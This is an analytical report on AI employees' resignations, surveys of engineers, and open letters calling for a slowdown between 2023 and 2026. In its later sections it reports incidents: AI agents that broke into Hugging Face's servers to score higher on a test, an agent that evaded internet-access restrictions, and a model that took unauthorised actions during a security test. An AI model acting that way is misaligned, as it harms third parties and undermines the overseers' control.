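Zhang and colleagues surveyed people in many countries who publish research, and respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia. Universities seldom build weapons, so many of these respondents were promising to resign over something their employer would probably never do. Aiken and colleagues surveyed company employees, 63 percent of whom worked for a firm that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015. Some people with strong objections were probably already working elsewhere, and a number of respondents said that concerns about the Pentagon had affected where they chose to work.

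Both American surveys also had very low response rates. Aiken and colleagues report 4 percent for theirs, but a later CSET comparison gives 1.4 percent for it, with 164 responses instead of 160, and 1.1 percent for RAND's. Engineers who dislike the military may be less likely to answer a questionnaire about it, particularly if the Pentagon paid for it, as it did for RAND's, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement*. Aiken and colleagues tested for this by removing references to defence from some invitations and found no clear difference in response, but the test was small.

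The surveys' questions differed at least as much as their samples. Zhang and colleagues named a weapon and asked whether other researchers should work on it. The Georgetown survey by Aiken and colleagues asked how people felt about doing Pentagon-funded work themselves, without first saying what the work was. RAND asked how comfortable people were with various uses, but someone can be uncomfortable with a project and still accept the job. An engineer could therefore be neutral in the Georgetown survey and strongly opposed in Zhang's without contradiction. When RAND asked about AI that uses lethal force without supervision, 71 percent were uncomfortable, roughly in line with Zhang's respondents. RAND's engineers were overwhelmingly comfortable with uses such as supply chains and disaster relief.

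The figure of 31 percent who would "resign or threaten to" should be read cautiously, because it concerns the least popular of the three applications and combines resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier. When Aiken and colleagues asked what people would do if their employer bid for one of the invented contracts, including the soldiers' headsets, resigning, protesting publicly and speaking out publicly were among the least popular answers. Avoiding the project was the most common response to the battlefield contracts. Many people might not know enough to do even that, since only 17 percent said they always knew who was funding the projects they worked on.

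All three surveys also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the release of ChatGPT, and opinion may have moved in either direction since.

### How many people left

The documented protests provide a rough check on what people say they will do. The shares below assume that everyone who publicly resigned had also signed the letter, which makes them slightly too high.

| Protest | Signers | Known resignations | Share of signers |
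|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Over 4,000 | About a dozen | 0.3% |
| Google, Dragonfly, 2018 | About 1,400 | About six | 0.4% |
| Microsoft, Army headsets, 2019 | 290 | None | 0% |
| Google, classified contract, 2026 | About 1,000 | Three by October | 0.3% |

If the Maven signers had resigned or threatened to at the 42 percent rate that Zhang's opponents of autonomous weapons said they would, about 1,700 people would have done so. The comparison is unfair to the signers in some ways, since Maven's software sorted drone footage and did not fire at anybody. Some signers may also have threatened to leave in private, and most never had to choose because Google gave way within two months. The 2026 contract is a better test because Google went ahead with it. Only about one signer in 330 had left publicly after six months, although others may have taken a new job without giving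 the reason.

These shares are lower than the 1 percent used for a broad petition in the illustrative model of a company's decision. If 0.3 percent of 3,000 signers left, replacing them would cost the invented company less than $2 million. Managers who have seen earlier petitions can make the same calculation, but they do not know in advance who will leave, and a dozen resignations from one important team would be more serious.

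### What leaving costs

Part of the gap between words and behaviour must be due to the money researchers would lose by leaving. AI companies pay much of a researcher's salary in shares that vest only after the employee has worked for a set time. Mills (2026) writes in *Scoop* that most researchers who have resigned over safety did so after years in the job, and presumably after those shares had vested, so they gave up future pay but kept what they had earned.

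Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave up more. He told Mills that he had been there for four months and needed six for his first shares to vest. Coxon argued that this made him more credible, since he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and has said that the money hardly affected his decision. The only comparable sacrifice on record is the one Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to make in 2024, before OpenAI let former employees keep their shares.

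For an ordinary software engineer, finding another job may be the bigger problem. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, found that hiring at twelve large American technology companies was 25 percent below its 2019 level. Engineering hiring was down by only 11 percent, but hiring of new graduates had fallen by about 65 percent. A young engineer at Google who objects to a contract is therefore in a much weaker position to threaten to quit than in 2018. People who can train large models have more leverage, because companies have been competing to hire them with very high pay.

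Even these specialists have few employers to choose from if they want to work on the most capable models. New laboratories find it hard to compete. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in summer 2025, but several researchers left in January 2026 and at least one of them went to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). A researcher who leaves one frontier developer over military work or the pace of development will usually find that the others have signed similar contracts or are going just as fast.

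### Departures over AI risk

Coxon had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and in his resignation post he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Someone who resigns over a contract such as Maven wants the company to drop it, which it can do. But people who leave because they think the whole industry is endangering humanity are asking for something no single employer can easily grant, so their resignations work mainly as public warnings.

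The best-known departures before his came in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a new company. Arab48's *مسؤول تقارير السلامة يغادر "أوبن إيه آي" ويحذر من "ثقافة معتلة"* (2026) relays an Al Jazeera report that links several such departures to disputes over whether safety or commercial interests should come first.

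*Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»* (Nikitas, 2026) lists nine scientists besides Coxon who had resigned from AI companies and issued warnings by September 2026. In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, joined them with an essay in The Atlantic. He called the company's culture broken and wanted AI developers to run like nuclear power plants, with layers of protection against human error. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down (*OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*, Formosa Deportiva), and it had just done both.

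Ten or eleven people is a tiny number compared with the 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers that one data company counts at ten AI firms. A resignation can still attract a great deal of publicity, and Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within a couple of days. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk after the post, and adds that the chief executives who then called for a slowdown drove it further. The attacks by AI agents that summer had also made people more willing to listen. None of this is evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI found it harder to hire.

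### Does restraint attract staff?

If a cautious reputation helps a company recruit, Anthropic should benefit most, and at first sight the numbers are striking. SignalFire's report on technology workers (2025) found that Anthropic kept 80 percent of its recent recruits for at least two years. Google DeepMind kept 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Engineers were also about eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the opposite direction, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to one. Anthropic did this while refusing to match Meta's highest salary offers.

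More recent figures are consistent with this. Beatrice Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that compiles public information on research and engineering staff. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI.

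The hiring ratios exaggerate the difference because they depend on growth as well as loyalty. Suppose two laboratories each lose 10 percent of their staff in a year, but one grows by 150 percent and the other by 20 percent. The first hires 16 people for each one who leaves and the second hires 3, although their employees are equally likely to leave. Zeki puts the yearly growth of Anthropic's research and engineering staff at 152 percent and OpenAI's at 97 percent. If those rates held in 2025, the ratios of 22 and 5.7 imply that Anthropic lost about 7 percent of its starting staff that year and OpenAI about 21 percent. That is still a large gap, but it is a factor of about three, while the hiring ratios differ by a factor of nearly four.

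The gap is much harder to connect with restraint. Anthropic is a successful young company, and its employees expected their shares to rise when it went public. SignalFire itself said some of the flow was to be expected, since Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had many long-standing staff. The two-point difference in retention between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan other reasons for leaving: rivals' pay offers, frustration at Google's position in the race, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies about to list. Zeki's researchers also cited DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing, which drove away people who had come to do open research. In Nolan's account, nobody mentions the Pentagon. Meta, which has no special reputation for caution, took almost as many of the leavers as Anthropic did.

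Anthropic already had its advantage in SignalFire's 2025 figures, months before it refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, so the refusal cannot have created that advantage, though it may have added to it. Testing this would require comparing moves between the laboratories in the months before and after the refusal, taking into account the pay on offer. Neither Zeki nor SignalFire has published such a comparison, and SignalFire's 2026 report gives no new retention figures for individual laboratories.

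The best evidence that reputation matters comes from individual cases. Coxon moved to Anthropic because he thought it took safety more seriously than its rivals, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He left after four months. A company that recruits people by promising caution also hires the people most likely to leave, and to say why, when it disappoints them.

Anthropic and OpenAI recruit from much the same places. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter on software careers, found that Google and Meta were the largest sources of hires for both companies. Their different stances on military work do not seem to have split the labour market in two.

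#### Defence companies

Refusals could restrain the military by leaving it short of skilled people. RAND's *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* records fears that the Pentagon was badly placed to recruit AI talent, because most of it worked for software companies that earned their money outside defence. Hiring data on defence companies are scarce. SignalFire's 2026 report covers twelve technology companies and six AI laboratories, none of which is primarily a defence contractor, so it cannot show whether firms such as Anduril and Palantir have trouble filling jobs.

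The surveys suggest that such firms have plenty of people to choose from. Three-quarters of the Georgetown respondents were positive or neutral about Pentagon-funded work. Defence contractors also draw on a partly different population, since almost 20 percent of their engineers in RAND's survey had served in the armed forces, compared with fewer than 2 percent in Silicon Valley. A general refusal by the quarter who object would hurt a project only if they included most of the few people able to do a particular job. Zhang's survey is more encouraging for protesters on this point, because its respondents were published researchers and were much more hostile to autonomous weapons. But they were cited somewhat less than the researchers who did not respond, so the field's leading figures may think differently.

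### Whether leaving weakens those who stay

Hirschman, writing about exit and voice, worried that the most dissatisfied people leave first and take their complaints with them. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Leike and Sutskever had led a team devoted to long-term risks, and after they left, the company no longer had that team. But former employees were also freer to talk, and several signed the *Right to Warn* letter that June.

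The resignations over Maven did not stop employee protest at Google in the short run. The letter about Dragonfly and the walkout over sexual harassment both followed within months. A dozen resignations could hardly have changed the balance of opinion in a company of Google's size.

Coxon's resignation seems to have led others to speak out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Beatrice Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that earlier leavers had rarely had such support from colleagues who stayed. At OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents, gave a figure of 70 percent if there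 were no stronger regulation or agreement to slow down.

These employees endorsed a belief, however, and Marks made clear that he spoke for himself, not for Anthropic. Neither he nor Hubinger threatened to leave or demanded that the company stop any particular project. Coxon had wanted more, and in his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish, he urged researchers at the laboratories to use the moment to demand different conditions.

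A slow drift of researchers between employers would be harder to notice than a few public resignations. If the DeepMind researchers who move to Anthropic are mostly those who care about safety or dislike military work, each move leaves Google with a slightly more compliant staff and gives Anthropic another employee who will hold it to its promises. Zeki's data record where people went and what they specialised in, but not what they thought of their employer. One could look for the drift by counting how many of each company's safety researchers sign successive letters, but the count would be unreliable because many signers stay anonymous.

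## Letters asking for a slowdown: 2023, 2025 and 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned in protest at the pace of the whole industry. Others took similar complaints to the industry or to governments in three documents. Signers of the first, in March 2023, asked for a pause of at least six months in training the strongest models. Signers of the second, in October 2025, asked for a ban on superintelligence. In July 2026, employees of the frontier developers asked only for help in building the means to slow down later. AI companies have since moved furthest towards this smallest request, but the letter may not be the only reason. A week before it appeared, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into another company's servers.

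| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development |
| Addressee | All AI laboratories; failing them, governments | None named | US government |
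| Signers | 31,810, almost all from outside the leading laboratories | 134,015, including politicians and celebrities | 1,324 by 2 August, all employees of AI companies |
| Immediate cost to the laboratories | Six months of training | The goal of building superintelligence | None |
| Result | No pause | No prohibition | Endorsed by OpenAI and Anthropic; met only in part by Washington |

### The pause letter of March 2023

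The Future of Life Institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. They also asked for independent audits before large training runs, official tracking of large pools of computing power, and public funding for safety research.

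No laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman replied in April that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed. Correcting an early draft of the letter, he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. At a Senate hearing in May he asked what anyone would do once the six months were over. That same month Google said it was training Gemini, and in December it claimed the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Google therefore spent part of the six months on the kind of training the signers wanted to stop.

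Musk, the most famous signer, was starting his own AI company. He had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March, two weeks before the date on the letter, and announced it in July. Its chatbot, Grok, followed in November. By xAI's own account, the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4, so training it did not break the letter's terms. But Musk was hiring researchers to catch up with companies he had asked to wait, and the letter, unlike a pledge, did not commit him to anything.

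The clearest official reply came from the European Parliament. On 17 April 2023 a dozen members working on the EU's AI Act published their own open letter, which mentioned the pause letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but agreed that AI needed urgent political attention. They asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a summit, but did not ask for a pause. They were already drafting AI rules, so the pause letter probably gave them another argument for their work rather than prompting their interest in AI.

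#### Why people signed

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) found that almost none of the early signers it covered had signed with much hope of a six-month pause either, and that a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 people: the first hundred signers whose addresses they could find and nearly every early signer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They received 37 replies and spoke to 21 signers. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer had not read the whole text.

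The signatories wanted somebody to take the speed of development seriously. Some hoped to help the developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "cover" to be cautious in a market where caution put them at a disadvantage. Others were addressing regulators. The roboticist Alan Winfield said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. The signatories' worries included misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. Only some feared that AI might escape human control.

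The study is an MIT course paper that has not been peer-reviewed, and about three-quarters of the people contacted did not reply. Struckman and Kupiec also did their interviews several weeks after the letter appeared, when it was clear that the laboratories had not paused, so some signers may have played down their earlier hopes. Even so, the answers are a reason not to count all 31,810 signatures as support for a pause. They also affect how to judge whether the letter failed, because someone who signed to attract regulators' attention got part of what they wanted when the European parliamentarians replied.

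### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

The institute's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, was shorter and went much further. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. The pause letter had a time limit and a technical threshold, the capability of GPT-4. The statement has neither, and it does not say who would impose the prohibition or judge whether the conditions have been met.

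The call for a ban on superintelligence appeared on 22 October 2025. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Wozniak signed it, as did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the retired admiral Mike Mullen; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter described them as a bipartisan coalition and soon reported over 50,000 signers. The heads of the leading laboratories did not sign. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, but a ban on superintelligence would have barred some of their companies from pursuing their declared goal.

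No government imposed a prohibition, and the laboratories went on to release much stronger models in 2026. The Statement showed that people from opposite ends of American politics would sign the same demand, which is a gain in legitimacy, though hard to measure. The most similar proposal from a laboratory came thirteen months later, on 30 November 2026, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Both texts make further progress depend on safety, but OpenAI's would let the companies proceed in stages and relies on agreement among laboratories, whereas the Statement relies on scientists and the public. There is little reason to credit the Statement for OpenAI's proposal,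 because a summer of accidents came between them.

### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published by AI company employees on 28 July 2026, said that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. It said that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together did not exist. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

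This caution allowed people with very different opinions to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* names two non-profits that helped organise the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and quotes signers' reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, also signed, although he had argued against a ban on superintelligence in a 2025 public debate with Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute.

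Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, welcomed the letter but thought it understated the danger. He would have asked for "the option to stop". The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also preferred Soares's wording but defended the final text, arguing that the word "stop" would have driven away many signers.

#### Who signed

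A copy of the list made on launch day has 1,134 signers, 267 of them (about 24 percent) anonymous. It includes Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Zvi noticed that xAI was missing. He also reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate, based on that evening's signers and LinkedIn headcounts, that about 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The headcounts are rough, but the rate at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed, was about three times OpenAI's, which fits with his having signed.

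OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, but neither was conceding to its staff. On 4 June, almost eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Signers at these two companies therefore risked little, and their signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than those of the Google employees who opposed their own managers. The signers also did not threaten to leave.

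The signature of Meta's chief scientist did not commit the company. In mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a version of its model, Muse, over safety and security concerns, which suggests he thought companies could make such decisions themselves.

### From August to December 2026

The first visible changes were pauses in training. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped some training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this followed two incidents, including one in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions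 during a British government security test. Both companies added systems that monitor their agents and halt suspicious activity. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of Guidelight, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than case-by-case decisions.

On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California asked all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate a pacing framework together and let outsiders verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The employees had just asked a government to do what their companies could not do alone, but the legislators replied, in effect, that governments were too slow and that the companies should start.

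#### The September commitments

Amodei went further than the employees' letter on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies had to slow the growth of AI's capabilities now. He set out three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents.
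- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step on its own. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Neither promise depended on the other. Altman also accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Like Altman, Musk did not endorse the whole plan. He wrote that "Dario is right" but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic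 CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

#### Governments

According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. After Trump met Xi Jinping in late September, however, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

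*Pacing the Frontier* had asked for technical and governance tools to let the world set the pace of AI development. An incident channel and company auditors could become part of such a system, but neither gives anyone the power to slow down a laboratory. By December, most of the detailed proposals for slowing laboratories down had come from non-profits and the companies themselves.

#### More pauses and more releases

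OpenAI stopped work again in late September, after an agent in one of its training runs evaded restrictions on internet access on the 20th. It paused all other training and use of its most capable models that involved outside tools, and shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Users would still have seen little sign of a slowdown. By mid-November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google had released two new models.

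On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve their own successors, and powers to pace development. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's parameters before it began, and that no incident had caused the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 employees to safety work, on top of dozens already transferred.

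Only one company paused, and its six weeks were about a quarter of the time the 2023 signers had asked for. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued during the pause, though Amodei said he would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January. He still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

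### Four objections, in 2023 and in 2026

Critics of the 2023 letter said that nobody could verify a pause, that only cautious laboratories would observe it, that the danger was exaggerated, and that the laboratories would have no use for the extra time. Events have since weakened some of these objections more than others.

#### Nobody could check it

The organisers of the 2023 letter wanted to use the computing power used in a training run as a stand-in for a model's strength, since only a few companies could afford the largest runs. They had no inspectors and no access to data centres. Amodei's embedded evaluators would provide that access, much as bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. But according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic and OpenAI have not given them everything an employee can see, partly to protect their trade secrets.

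Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a check that requires less trust. Companies would regularly publish how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on making models more capable and 19 percent on serving customers. A cap on the first share would force it to move computing power to serving customers or to safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve one another, by a year, which they consider too short to solve the underlying problem.

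OpenAI has published a different measure, the change in its models' perplexity over time, and suggested that other companies do the same (Zvi, in *AI #196*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It would show progress in pretraining but miss much of what companies gain from later training, and outsiders would still need someone to confirm the numbers.

#### It would bind only the cautious

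Bill Gates declined to sign in 2023 because he did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Others feared that China would catch up. Tegmark answered that everyone loses if anyone's AI escapes control, so there is no point in winning the race. The letter also listed human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, among the technologies society had already chosen to restrain.

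By the autumn of 2026 analysts had more specific answers. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, which slower research would not remove. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies released new models later, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy and might slow down too.

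These arguments support a slowdown of months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States would need an agreement with China. He wants American companies to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that they are serious. If he is right about the time needed, the objection still applies to any purely American plan.

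#### The danger was exaggerated

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and others said in 2023 that the letter promoted science fiction at the expense of present harms. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called it virtue signalling. The Future of Life Institute held that the risk came from AI's competence, not from malice or consciousness. The break-ins of 2026 illustrate that view well, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to score higher on a test.

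Suspicion of commercial motives has grown, however. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and announced its delay eleven days later. A company that markets itself as cautious can profit from warnings about its competitors. Postponing a model is still stronger evidence of sincerity than signing a letter, because the company risks losing ground to rivals, who are seldom more than a few months behind. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's schedule would have slipped anyway.

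#### There was nothing to do with the time

Altman raised this objection in 2023, and Amodei repeated it in September 2026. Amodei wrote that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to deceive or attack anybody, and studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. He expects an extra year or two to be useful now because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine.

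This argument applies to only part of the 2023 request. The signers also wanted time for audits, oversight of computing power and new regulators, and lawmakers could have worked on these whatever the models could do. In July 2026, the employees wrote that the world lacked the tools to pace development. Governments might have begun work on those tools three years earlier.

### Did the letter cause the pauses?

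Some people in the industry credited *Pacing the Frontier* with the August training pauses. Roon, a commentator who many believe is an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible "success story" for the letter. But the signers had not asked anyone to pause, and the companies gave other reasons for pausing.

| Company | Decision | Date | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks | Partly under way by 29 July; described in August | The break-in at Hugging Face |
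| Anthropic | Paused training of unreleased models for several weeks | Disclosed at the end of August | Two incidents reported in late July |
| Anthropic | Promised access for embedded evaluators | 12 September | Faster automation of AI research; the break-in |
| OpenAI | Paused tool-using work with its strongest models | Late September | An agent's evasion of internet restrictions |
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | 30 November | A higher standard of safety, not an incident |

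Judging by the dates, the letter is least likely to have caused OpenAI's first pause. Zvi's post of 29 July, the day after the letter appeared, mentions a podcast in which Altman had already described a partial halt and said that the break-in had forced it. If this was the start of the two-week pause that OpenAI described in August, the letter cannot have caused it. Anthropic's first pause probably began later, so the dates alone don't settle whether the letter caused it. However, Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the letter.

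OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly endorsed the letter, so crediting it for their pauses would have done them no harm and might have made them look good. This makes their explanation that the incidents prompted the pauses more believable.

The incidents contributed to the letter, but perhaps less than its timing suggests. Nolan reports that the wave of rogue agents prompted it, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, one week before the letter was published. But employees of rival companies would have struggled to agree on a text and collect more than a thousand names in seven days, and the letter's central idea resembles Anthropic's research from June. The organisers may well have started before the break-in and found that it made signatures easier to collect.

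#### Insiders, a smaller demand or the incidents

The pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence had about 24 and 100 times as many signers as *Pacing the Frontier*, respectively, but no frontier developer endorsed either. The obvious difference is that the 2026 signers built the systems they were worried about. A reader of Zvi's post who sometimes talks to policymakers wrote that such letters are useful because officials know they cannot judge the subject themselves, and a credible warning gives them cover to act. Experts can have this influence without threatening to resign.

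But insiders had warned before, with much less effect. The heads of three leading laboratories signed the extinction statement in 2023 and kept competing. In 2024 more than 100 current and former employees supported California's SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Another of Zvi's readers doubted that the new letter would do better, because employees have power over their managers but little over American foreign policy.

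The modest demand best explains the endorsements. Supporting research into future tools required no sacrifice from OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, while promising to stop training would have required a large one. The modest demand also explains how Sawyer, Ball and people who wanted an immediate slowdown could sign the same text. But it cannot explain why the two companies then did more than the signers had asked for, by halting training and giving evaluators access.

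The incidents explain that much better. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind: the speed at which AI was taking over AI research, and the Hugging Face attack. The state legislators cited the same kind of behaviour as in the attack. Government action also began before the letter. The Trump administration started to control the release of new models after Anthropic revealed in April what its Mythos model could do to software security. It was still doing so in July, and by then it had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks.

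The letter may have helped the companies coordinate. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the 2023 letter, had told Struckman and Kupiec that companies would not pause because they did not trust their competitors to do the same. In July 2026 each company could see that senior people at its rivals publicly favoured preparing for a slowdown. Six weeks later Amodei used the letter's title for his essay and linked to its website, and Altman soon matched Amodei's promise on evaluators. Public support from people at rival companies probably made both steps easier, though neither man has said so.

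The incidents explain Anthropic's delay in November less well than they explain the other decisions. Amodei wrote that the delay was not due to any incident, and he announced it under the heading "Pacing the Frontier". But he had signed the letter himself, and his company had been calling for a way to slow development since June, so his signature and the delay may both reflect a view he already held.

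## The 2023 extinction-risk statement: official language and public opinion

The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 contained no request, whereas the signers of the slowdown letters all wanted somebody to act, if only by helping to build the tools for a slowdown. The statement therefore can't be judged by the concessions it won. It could change only how officials and the public talk about the danger. Such changes are relatively easy to trace, because politicians have repeated the statement word for word and pollsters have put the same words to the public.

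### One sentence and no demand

In 22 words, the signers assert that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to society as a whole. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release, Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

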